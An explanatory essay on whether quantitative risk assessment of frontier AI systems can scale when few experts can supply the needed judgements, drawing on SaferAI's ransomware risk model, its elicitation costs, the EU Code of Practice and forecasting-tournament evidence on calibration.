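# Can quantitative risk assessment of AI systems scale when few people can perform it?

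## What quantitative risk assessment of AI is and why it may not scale

Quantitative risk assessment of AI puts numbers on how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, how large that harm would be, and how uncertain these estimates are. Engineers have long used a similar method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), for nuclear reactors and aircraft. They break an accident into separate events, give each event a probability, and combine the probabilities into a figure for the whole accident. Researchers are now trying to adapt this method to frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given time, mainly to assess the risks of cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over an AI system. Many of the numbers have to come from expert judgement, which few people can supply. So even if the method works on one system, it may be impossible to apply to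 all the systems that seem to need it.

### Risk, scenarios and factors

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, which has three parts: a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood and its consequences. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards, leaves out the scenario and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The three-part definition suits AI better, because an expert asked for "the probability of harm from AI" without a scenario has nothing definite to estimate.

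A risk scenario is one specified path from a hazard to a harm. Touzet and colleagues ask for a description of the initial hazard, the conditions that must hold, the events in between in causal order, the safeguards that might stop them and the final harm. "A criminal group uses a chatbot to write invoices in a supplier's name, a clerk at a mid-sized firm pays one, and the bank fails to recall the money" comes close to meeting this standard, while "Criminals misuse a chatbot" is too vague. A risk factor is any quantity in the scenario that needs a value. A risk model, which is different from an AI model, is the structure that combines the risk factors into an estimate of harm.

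In a quantitative risk assessment, an AI system's capabilities are only an input. A high score on a hacking test does not show who will get access to the system, whom they will attack or how well the victims will defend themselves. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

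### A small example

Take the invoice fraud. Four risk factors give the damage to expect in a year:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

The values below are made up for illustration. Access to an AI system raises two of the four factors, because it lets the groups prepare more attempts and write more convincing ones.

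| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$22.5 million** |

Without AI, the groups make 1,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed. With AI, they make 1,500, of which 45 succeed. The uplift, meaning the increase due to AI access, is $12.5 million a year. The number of attempts and the success rate each grew by only half, but because they multiply, the total grew by a factor of 2.25.

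The hard part of this calculation is estimating the 3%. Nobody has watched 1,500 attempts with this system, so someone has to judge the figure. If experts can only narrow it to between 2% and 6%, the expected damage lies anywhere from $15 million to $45 million. Assessors usually carry such ranges through the calculation with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results.

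A second difficulty is that factors tend to move together. Suppose the AI system is equally likely to double the number of attempts or leave it unchanged, and likewise for the chance of success. Each factor then grows by half on average, as in the table. If the two are independent, both double with a probability of one in four, and the expected damage is again $22.5 million. But if one underlying skill, such as fluent writing, drives both, they double together half the time. The expected damage rises to $25 million, and the chance that the true figure is $40 million rises from one in four to one in two. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. Dropping it requires more judgement, since a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be linked and a model with ten has forty-five. Realistic models have many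 factors because an event such as a ransomware attack succeeds only through a series of steps, each with its own probability.

### Why AI assessment leans on judgement

An engineer assessing a power grid can diagram its generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each kind fails, and calculate how often the grid will fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses this comparison to explain why the same procedure does not work for AI. A neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates. Its behaviour results from training, which nobody fully understands, and further training or a new release can change it.

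There is also little failure history. The catastrophes that the risk models describe have not happened. Cyber attacks are common, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, and sources differ widely on the damage. The baseline risk without AI is also becoming harder to estimate. As attackers come to use AI routinely, there will be no new clear cases of attacks made without it, and the baseline will have to come from experiments with recruited participants.

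AI systems also take more work to assess because they are general-purpose. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail before they assess it. No such list exists for a system that writes software, answers questions about chemistry and operates other programs, so assessors must use their judgement to pick a few scenarios out of a very large number. Leaving scenarios out biases the result, and the workshop participants suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk.

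Adversaries also make risk harder to estimate because they adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. Attackers learn from their failures and design the next attempt accordingly, so a simple statistical model that treats each attack as an independent draw from the same distribution underestimates the chance that one eventually gets through.

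Nuclear safety assessment also relies on expert judgement, though less than AI risk assessment does. Jackson and colleagues describe expert elicitation in AI as partly compensating for evaluations that fail to measure the quantities used in a risk model. An experiment that gives novices a hacking task, some with AI and some without, directly measures part of the uplift from AI. More such experiments would leave less for experts to guess, but they cannot measure how many criminal groups will attempt attacks or how those groups will respond to new defences.

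Wisakanto and colleagues adapt to the lack of data by asking for less precision. Assessors using their framework place a scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, which run from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one in a trillion. A band is easier to defend than a point estimate, but choosing one still requires someone who understands the scenario.

### Forecasters and domain experts

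Expert elicitation uses structured procedures to obtain numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from people. In the example, a facilitator would describe the AI system to a panel, perhaps with its scores on relevant tests, and ask how many of a hundred attempts by groups that have the system would succeed. Panellists would give a range as well as a best guess. Under the Delphi method, a common form of elicitation, they first answer alone, then see one another's anonymised reasons and revise. The procedures are structured because unaided judgement goes wrong in known ways. For instance, people tend to overestimate the probability of an attack after a similar one has been widely publicised.

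A good panellist should be well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the events to which she gives a 20% chance should occur. Checking this takes many estimates with known outcomes. No such outcomes exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so evidence of calibration must come from other questions. Calibration also does not guarantee insight. Someone who answers "2%" for every fraud attempt because that is the historical average will be perfectly calibrated as long as nothing changes, but won't know how a new AI system affects the figure.

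This is why the field distinguishes forecasters from domain experts. A forecaster is skilled at turning evidence into probabilities, and the best, called superforecasters, have shown unusual accuracy in tournaments. A domain expert knows the hazard, such as network intrusion or virology, but may never have stated a probability. According to the comparison by Jackson and colleagues, domain experts give the most valid estimates but are scarce, and those who also know enough about AI are even scarcer. The workshop participants nevertheless thought meaningful estimates require both kinds of knowledge. They thought forecasters might partly substitute for these experts, but left open whether a forecaster could estimate how much a given AI capability helps with one technical step of a cyber attack.

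### The argument against covering every system

The people who build these methods raise the problem of scale themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues list the scarcity of qualified experts among the limits of their framework, and add that a deep assessment may be impractical for an organisation with little capacity or an urgent decision. Besides the remarks on scarce experts described above, the 2026 workshop paper raises a wider concern that risk modelling and AI evaluation are both under-resourced and will struggle to keep up with new risks. This evidence is practitioners' testimony, not a count of qualified people. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Wisakanto is an author of both. Still, designers of a method have little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to use.

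Let an intensive assessment be a full quantitative assessment with scenarios, elicited estimates and independent review. The worry can then take the form of an argument:

1. A useful assessment needs judgements that only skilled people can supply.
2. Such people are few.
3. The assessments that the world needs exceed what these people can do.
4. Neither more people, nor the reuse of earlier work, nor automation will close the gap.

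Therefore, intensive assessment cannot cover every system.

The second premise is not enough by itself to show that assessment cannot scale, because a few specialists can handle a small amount of work. Let N be the number of assessments due in a year, h the hours of expert work in each, E the number of qualified people, and t the hours each can give in a year. The argument is that the work required, N × h, is greater than the time available, E × t, and will remain so. Training raises E. Reusing parts of old risk models lowers h, and having language models make some of the estimates would lower it too.

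All of these quantities change over time. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, the framework's project page, concedes that rapid progress in AI may quickly make an assessment out of date. One system would then need several assessments, and N would grow faster than the number of systems. However, Jackson and colleagues expect a working knowledge of AI to become more common among domain experts, which would raise E without any training programme. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it is a prediction about all the remedies together.

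The first premise depends on what "useful" means. A regulator checking whether expected damage exceeds a fixed limit needs all four factors of the fraud example. A developer choosing between a safeguard that halves the chance of success and one that cuts the number of attempts by a tenth can rank them without knowing the damage per success, since it multiplies both results equally. Jackson and colleagues note more generally that a risk model may be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. The amount of expert judgement an assessment needs therefore depends partly on how ambitious a question it has to answer.

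### What the European Code of Practice asks for

Current rules do not require full quantification. The most detailed are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative (numbers attached to ranked categories) or qualitative estimates of risk, in the form of a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. Its examples range from a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", through a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues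 report that it does not define them and that the field has no consensus on what they are.

A developer can therefore satisfy the wording on estimates without an elicited probability. This relieves only some of the pressure on experts, because somebody who rates a biological risk "moderate" must still know what prevents a novice from making a weapon. Without stated probabilities, it is also impossible to compare two developers' estimates or check them later against events. However, Ziosi and colleagues stress that numbers can compress uncertainty and suggest a precision that the evidence does not support, so "moderate" may be more honest than a figure from a weak panel.

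### What tiered assessment concedes

Tiered assessment matches the depth of the work to how dangerous a system is thought to be. It assumes the argument's conclusion is correct and lowers N by reserving intensive assessment for some systems, which then have to be chosen. The Code already has a mild version of this, since the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Developers run lighter tests, which may be automated, at set points in a model's life, and do a full assessment at least before they place it on the market. "Full" here means that all the steps take place, but the estimates may be qualitative, so a full assessment can fall well short of an intensive one.

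Wisakanto and colleagues also let assessors choose the depth of an assessment, from a quick scan of broad categories to an analysis of how separate risks interact. The choice may depend on the system's potential impact, but also on the time and expertise the organisation has. A light assessment makes sense for a system that poses little danger, but an organisation can also end up with one because no virologist was available, even if the system is dangerous. Choosing the depth by danger alone avoids this problem, but assessors must then sort the systems before anyone has studied them in depth, and a dangerous system misjudged at that stage gets only a light assessment.

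## Where expert judgement enters an assessment and what it costs

The argument that assessment cannot scale starts from the claim that useful estimates need skilled people. The best-documented case for testing this claim is a set of nine risk models of AI-aided cyber attack that SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method, which has six steps: choose scenarios, break them into factors, set a baseline without AI, choose risk indicators, elicit estimates of the uplift from AI, and combine the estimates.

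A human panel estimated the uplift in only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small company, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. SaferAI used language models for the other eight, because suitable experts were scarce and eliciting their estimates took so much of their time.

### Choosing scenarios and breaking them into factors

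SaferAI's staff built each scenario from an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They took the attackers from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the best state hacking units, and the targets from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure. In the methodology paper's example, there are 560 possible combinations. The staff favoured attacks that had been common, and removed implausible combinations (such as hobbyists attacking power grids), near-duplicates, and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds. The nine remaining scenarios range from invoice fraud by an amateur to the theft of weapons designs by a state.

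Choosing scenarios takes a modest amount of specialist time, and the same scenarios can be used for many AI systems. But someone has to judge where AI will matter before anyone has estimated its effect. Nine scenarios also cover only part of the field, and Murray and colleagues expect that covering much more of it at the same accuracy would take many more risk models.

The staff then broke each scenario into attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage, the same four kinds of factor as in the invoice-fraud example. For the chance of success they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving from one machine to another. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. In the ransomware scenario they dropped persistence, meaning a foothold that survives a reboot, because ransomware groups now often finish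 within a day and don't need one. They also dropped password theft because another tactic already covered most of it. These choices take working knowledge of ransomware, but a few people can make them once and write down their reasons.

The shortage of expert time also shaped the structure of the risk models. Attack trees, which map the routes an intruder might take through a network, would have shown more detail, but Murray and colleagues decided against them partly because the elicitation they require might be infeasible. Instead, they ask for a single probability per tactic, even where the intruder uses the tactic repeatedly. Panellists therefore answer fewer but harder questions. To estimate lateral movement, the spread from machine to machine, a panellist has to consider how many moves the attack needs and how much easier each becomes after the last, then combine these into one percentage.

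### Setting the baseline

The baseline describes the same attack by people who get no useful help from AI. It has sixteen factors for the ransomware scenario, and SaferAI later asked the panel about ten of them.

| Factor | Baseline | Put to the panel? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | Yes |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Yes |
| Reconnaissance (finding a vulnerable company) | 100% | No |
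| Resource development (obtaining tools) | 100% | No |
| Initial access | 60% | Yes |
| Execution (running hostile code) | 50% | Yes |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | Yes |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | No |
| Lateral movement | 65% | Yes |
| Collection (gathering files) | 90% | No |
| Command and control (directing the attack remotely) | 90% | No |
| Exfiltration (copying files out) | 85% | No |
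| Impact (encrypting files, disabling backups) | 80% | Yes |
| Victim pays | 30% | Yes |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | Yes |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | Yes |

SaferAI's staff drew on surveys, court cases and reports by security firms, and used their judgement where records were missing. Hardly anyone publishes how many attacks fail, so the figure of 200 attempts a year has no direct source. One worldwide count for 2022 gave 493 million ransomware attempts, or about 160,000 per ransomware criminal, so it probably included every scan or phishing email. The staff therefore estimated the number in three indirect ways. The working capacity of a ten-person team gave 150 attempts, the record of successful attacks per criminal gave 350, and the number of ransoms a team needs to stay motivated gave 400. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500, because they gave the capacity estimate the most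 weight. Another careful analyst could have chosen 350, which would have raised the estimated damage by 75%.

One specialist then reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches errors, Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and three errors, and a planted error may be easier to spot than an honest misjudgement. A reviewer who receives a finished model may also stay close to its numbers. SaferAI's cyber report suggests that several experts could build models and then reconcile them, at greater expense.

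Much of the baseline work is research that a capable generalist can do if a specialist checks it. Generalists can also run some of the checks, such as whether the implied incomes are realistic. The baseline implies a ransom income of $2.1 million a year for each group, or about $210,000 per member before costs, which is believable for this kind of crime.

### Choosing risk indicators

To connect the baseline to a particular AI system, SaferAI needed a measurable property of that system. The staff considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. For the human panel, the staff picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark to represent five levels of AI capability. This work requires more knowledge of AI evaluation than of crime. Language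 models ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and a cybersecurity expert checked a sample of the ranking.

The fit between indicators and factors is often loose. SaferAI tied ransom negotiation to Cybench because some of the benchmark's puzzles involve cryptography, and strong encryption gives an extortionist leverage. Many panellists found it hard to infer anything about extortion from these puzzles. The looser the fit, the more panellists have to rely on their own knowledge. Conditioning every factor on both benchmarks might help, but with five levels on each, panellists would have to answer questions about 25 combinations instead of five.

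### Eliciting the effect of AI

The method depends most heavily on rare skill at this step. In a typical question, the panellist assumes that a certain task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten. She then estimates how likely the criminal group would be to gain administrator rights on a small company's network. To do this, she has to infer from one task what else such a system could do, and then judge how much this would help an already skilled criminal. She gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, her confidence that the true value lies between them, and her reasons.

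SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method in which panellists discuss their first answers before revising them. Superforecasters ran the discussion in an online workshop.

The panel's estimates draw on knowledge of how ransomware groups operate and how AI systems are trained. Some panellists thought AI would add few new ransomware groups because technical ability is not the main obstacle. Newcomers usually work under an established ransomware brand, and one brand, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its affiliates. Others replied that newcomers could do without a brand by using old, publicly available ransomware code. On extortion, the panel discussed whether an AI system that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating. In older systems these abilities tended to improve together, but newer training methods,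 which concentrate on technical tasks, may have weakened the link. A good forecaster could weigh these points after hearing them, but it is much less certain that she could have raised them herself.

Panellists who knew the field did not always estimate carefully, however. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for one factor at all five capability levels, which implies that a much stronger AI system would make no difference to that factor.

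### What one panel cost

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a strong record in the field or had taken part in similar studies. Nine accepted, or about one in five. The other 34 may have been able to do the work but were too busy or thought the pay too low. The acceptance rate matters to anyone trying to run such a panel because it measures how many people a small organisation could recruit for a demanding task.

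Each panellist estimated ten factors at five levels, making 50 estimates per round. SaferAI had already dropped six other factors with a baseline of 85% or more, as the table above shows. Keeping them would have raised the count to 80 per round. Over two rounds, the nine panellists made up to 900 estimates. Each estimate had four numbers, so the panel provided up to 3,600 numbers, plus written reasons.

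SaferAI estimates that one such scenario takes about eight weeks and $10,000. If the panellists received all the money, each earned about $1,100, or $11 per estimate. At five minutes per estimate, 900 estimates take 75 hours of expert time, and at fifteen minutes they take 225 hours, excluding the workshop. Both totals are illustrative, but they give a rough idea of h, the expert hours per assessment, for a single scenario.

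| | One scenario | All nine at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (two rounds) | up to 900 | up to 8,100 |
| Places on panels | 9 | 81 |
| Cost | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Time, one panel after another | 8 weeks | 72 weeks |

The right-hand column is based on ten factors per scenario, but simpler attacks have fewer steps, so the true total could be lower. Panels could also work in parallel, but SaferAI would have to fill up to 81 places at once. Filling all 81 would take 387 invitations at the same acceptance rate, with nobody serving twice. An AI company could easily afford $90,000, but recruiting that many specialists or waiting 72 weeks would be much harder. SaferAI designed its risk models so that finished ones can be reused for later AI systems, which spreads the money and effort over more assessments if the estimates hold up.

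### From estimates to a risk figure

Combining the estimates takes statistical skill and software, and no further knowledge of crime. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With the baseline values, leaving out the two steps that always succeed, the product is

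0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

so about one attempt in sixteen succeeds. The average ransom is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, because most victims refuse to pay. Adding the recovery cost gives damage of about $0.8 million per success. The expected damage for the whole scenario is then

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

Now suppose a panel thinks a certain AI system would raise the chance of initial access from 60% to 75%, of execution from 50% to 60%, and of privilege escalation from 70% to 80% (these values are invented). The chance of success then rises from 6.4% to 11%, and the expected damage rises to about $175 million, even if the number of criminals and the number of attempts stay the same.

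Errors multiply in the same way. If the panel sets each of its ten factors 10% too high, the result is about 2.6 times what it should be. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a panel that overrates AI on one factor may well overrate it on the others.

SaferAI left out the four factors with baselines of 85% or 90%, which saved each panellist 20 estimates per round but ignored some possible uplift. Because the factors are multiplied together, expected damage would grow by at most 18% if AI raised any one of these four to certainty, but by 71% if it raised them all.

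In practice, SaferAI gives each factor a probability distribution and arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. People tend to report the most likely value, which can differ from the average, and multiplying the most likely values would ignore that difference. For quantities such as the number of attempts, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If someone thinks 200 attempts most likely, but anything from 100 to 900 possible, the mean is 300. SaferAI then uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine the distributions into a range for the total damage.

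Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The exercise therefore shows how much money and effort such an assessment takes, but not yet that it produces an accurate estimate.

### Why dependence calls for still more judgement

Multiplying the steps' probabilities works even if the steps are not independent, as long as panellists estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose half of all small companies have poor defences, and an intruder always gains both access and administrator rights there, but gains neither at the rest. Each step then succeeds half the time overall. But an intruder who has gained access must be in a poorly defended company, and is therefore certain to gain administrator rights too. The correct product is 50% × 100% = 50%. Panellists have to account for this dependence in their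 heads, and one who forgets the condition and answers 50% both times arrives at 25%.

SaferAI leaves out most of the dependence between other factors, such as the number of attempts and the damage. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will try them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. The simulation preserves one kind of link by taking all the values in a run from the same panellist, so someone who expects AI to help criminals everywhere produces runs in which every factor is high. But within one panellist's answers, higher damage does not make a high number of attempts any more likely.

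Statisticians can add such links with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one. A common type needs a correlation for every pair of factors. For the panel's ten factors, that means 45 correlations in addition to each panellist's 50 estimates, or 225 if the correlations change with the level of AI capability. The sixteen factors of the full baseline have 120 pairs. Correlations are also hard to judge, and they have to be consistent with one another. If attempts closely follow profits, and profits closely follow damage, attempts cannot fall sharply as damage rises.

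SaferAI has not used copulas because it doubts that poorly estimated correlations would improve the results. Jackson and colleagues also list the difficulty of eliciting well-calibrated values as a limit of Bayesian networks. A less demanding approach would be to assume that a single common cause, such as the AI system's general ability, links all ten factors. This takes only ten numbers, one per factor, but misses links that have another cause, such as defenders' spending.

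### Narrow questions or one direct question

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that breaking the problem up makes the total more accurate. He would give cybersecurity experts a full description of the AI system and ask them directly for the median damage in a year. He thinks benchmark scores carry too little information about what a system would do in the world, and that the largest uncertainties lie outside the narrow questions. Attacks may become much more common once they pay well, defenders may respond, criminals may run out of easy targets, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe. Experts who estimate the total can allow for these possibilities, which are left out when fixed factors are multiplied.

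Roger is also wary of the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers decide how the steps combine when they choose the structure, so this disagreement doesn't appear in the result. He still wants experts to explain their estimates, with explicit models if they like, so that others can check the reasoning.

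SaferAI replies that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. It also points to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a quantity into parts improved the estimates, though it concedes that these studies are old and may not apply to AI risk. Its other main argument is that a single total does not show where the risk comes from. A company deciding whether to spend money on preventing access or on protecting backups needs estimates for each step.

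The two sides also disagree about ambiguity. SaferAI worries that experts asked for a total will each imagine a different scenario, so their answers will not be comparable. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues lists a similar drawback for narrow questions, because experts may imagine different mechanisms for each step and the combined estimate may then describe no coherent attack. SaferAI says it does not know whether the gains on individual questions remain once the answers are combined.

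Asking directly for total damage at five capability levels takes five estimates per panellist per round instead of 50, or 90 for the whole panel instead of 900. An assessment of one specific AI system would need only one estimate per panellist per round. Direct questions would still require experts, and might require broader ones, because a panellist who estimates total damage has to understand the technical attack, the criminal market and the response of defenders. Roger's proposal therefore challenges the amount of expert work an assessment needs more than the claim that it needs experts.

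An experiment could settle which method is more accurate. Organisers would randomly divide comparable experts into two groups and give both the same information about the same AI systems. One group would answer narrow questions, and the organisers would combine the answers. The other would estimate the totals directly. Both would forecast things that someone will later measure, such as next year's ransom payments by small companies. The forecasts would have to reflect the safeguards and defences actually in place. SaferAI's own estimates instead assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system and that defences stay the same, so nobody could check them directly against later records. The experiment would need many forecasts, because either method could do better on one or two by luck.

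It should also give both methods the same number of expert hours. Direct questions take less time, so the organisers could spend the difference on more panellists or a longer discussion. If the direct group did at least as well with equal hours, a regulator who only wants to know whether damage will exceed a limit would have little reason to pay for hundreds of narrow estimates. A company choosing between safeguards would still want some of them. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and compare the results, but has so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

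## How rare the skill is and how it can be checked

Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists SaferAI invited joined its ransomware panel, which shows how hard such people are to recruit. That is different from the argument's second premise, that few people can make good estimates. Nobody can count those people without a way to tell good estimators from bad ones.

### Three abilities

A panel estimating how much an AI system helps with one step of an attack needs skill in calibrated forecasting, knowledge of the hazard, and knowledge of what AI systems change in practice. Someone who knows the hazard may not know what AI changes, and vice versa. For example, a virologist may never have asked a chatbot to troubleshoot an experiment, and an engineer who builds chatbots may never have worked in a laboratory.

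Requiring one person to have all three abilities leaves few candidates. Suppose that, among 1,000 specialists in network intrusion, one in five knows AI systems well and one in fifty is an outstanding forecaster (both shares are invented). Only four people would have all three abilities if the abilities are unrelated, though more would if they tend to go together. A panel can also spread the abilities over several members, as SaferAI did when superforecasters led the discussion among its cybersecurity experts.

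Workshop participants in the paper by Jackson and colleagues thought people who know both a hazard and AI were especially scarce, but nobody has counted even this group. Of the three abilities, only forecasting has a standard test that scores people's probabilities against what happened.

### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

The usual test is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between a forecast and what happened. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who puts an event at 90%:

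The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

The event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Scores range from 0, the best, to 2, the worst. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, a property that *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) stresses. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.42. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.50.

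Mellers and her colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. In the first season, which began in September 2011, 2,246 participants forecast political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the end of the year. They could update their forecasts until each question closed. After 85 questions, the organisers took the five best performers from each of twelve experimental groups and formed five elite teams from these 60 people. Mellers and her colleagues call them the top 2%, although 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 2.7%.

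The 60 did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if luck had produced the first-year results. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
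| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in its last week. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, over hundreds of questions, superforecasters' accuracy did not fall as expected for two years in a row.

Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from forecasting more often and talking to one another. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. A risk panel that answers each question twice and then disbands would lose part of this benefit, so the first-week scores are a fairer guide to how much a superforecaster would add to such a panel. Superforecasters still had a large advantage in those scores.

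The 2% is a poor measure of scarcity, however, because the organisers chose the cut-off. If they had taken the top 10%, there would have been about five times as many superforecasters, presumably with somewhat worse scores. Nobody has established how good a forecaster has to be for a risk panel. The participants were also an unusual group. All had a degree, almost two thirds had postgraduate training, and all had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to get in.

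The tournament also shows that identifying skill requires averaging scores over many questions, because luck can strongly affect the score on any one. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31, though the teams' forecasts may have been reasonable. The tournament could collect enough questions to average out this kind of luck because they stayed open for 102 days on average.

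Finding skilled forecasters may be worth the effort. Atanasov (2023) cites evidence that a crowd's accuracy can depend more on its members' skill than on the methods used to elicit and combine their forecasts. If that holds for risk panels, a better Delphi procedure would only partly make up for less skilled panellists.

### Whether the skill carries over to AI risk

Political forecasting is quite different from assessing AI risk, but the skill has transferred to other subjects before. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* compared specialists with the public, and it also points to a group of practised forecasters who appear to have beaten experts in infectious-disease modelling on several pandemic questions. These forecasters had the advantage that the pandemic constantly produced new data.

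AI catastrophe produces no such data. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in the risks. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor summarise the AI results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

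Members of each group also disagreed with one another. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of the experts gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster. Months of argument changed few minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. Since nobody can score these forecasts before 2100, participants earned rewards for predicting one another's forecasts. Doing this well shows that someone understands the other participants, which is a good guide to the truth only if those participants have good evidence.

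The tournament also included questions with nearer deadlines. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject specialists did equally well overall, so someone assembling a panel can draw on either group.

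Superforecasters and specialists may both have forecast advances in AI badly. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with summaries written by a language model, superforecasters gave the advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 9.7% for something that happens gives a Brier score of 1.63, and a forecast of 24.6% gives 1.14. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would have given 0.5. These figures are secondhand and cover only a handful of questions, which amount to fewer independent tests than their number suggests because advances in AI tend to come together. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a good record of forecasting politics makes someone a good judge of what AI will be able to do.

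### Forecasts of biological risk

One way to avoid this weakness is to tell people what the AI system can do and ask only about the consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI systems had reached certain capabilities or that various safeguards were in place.

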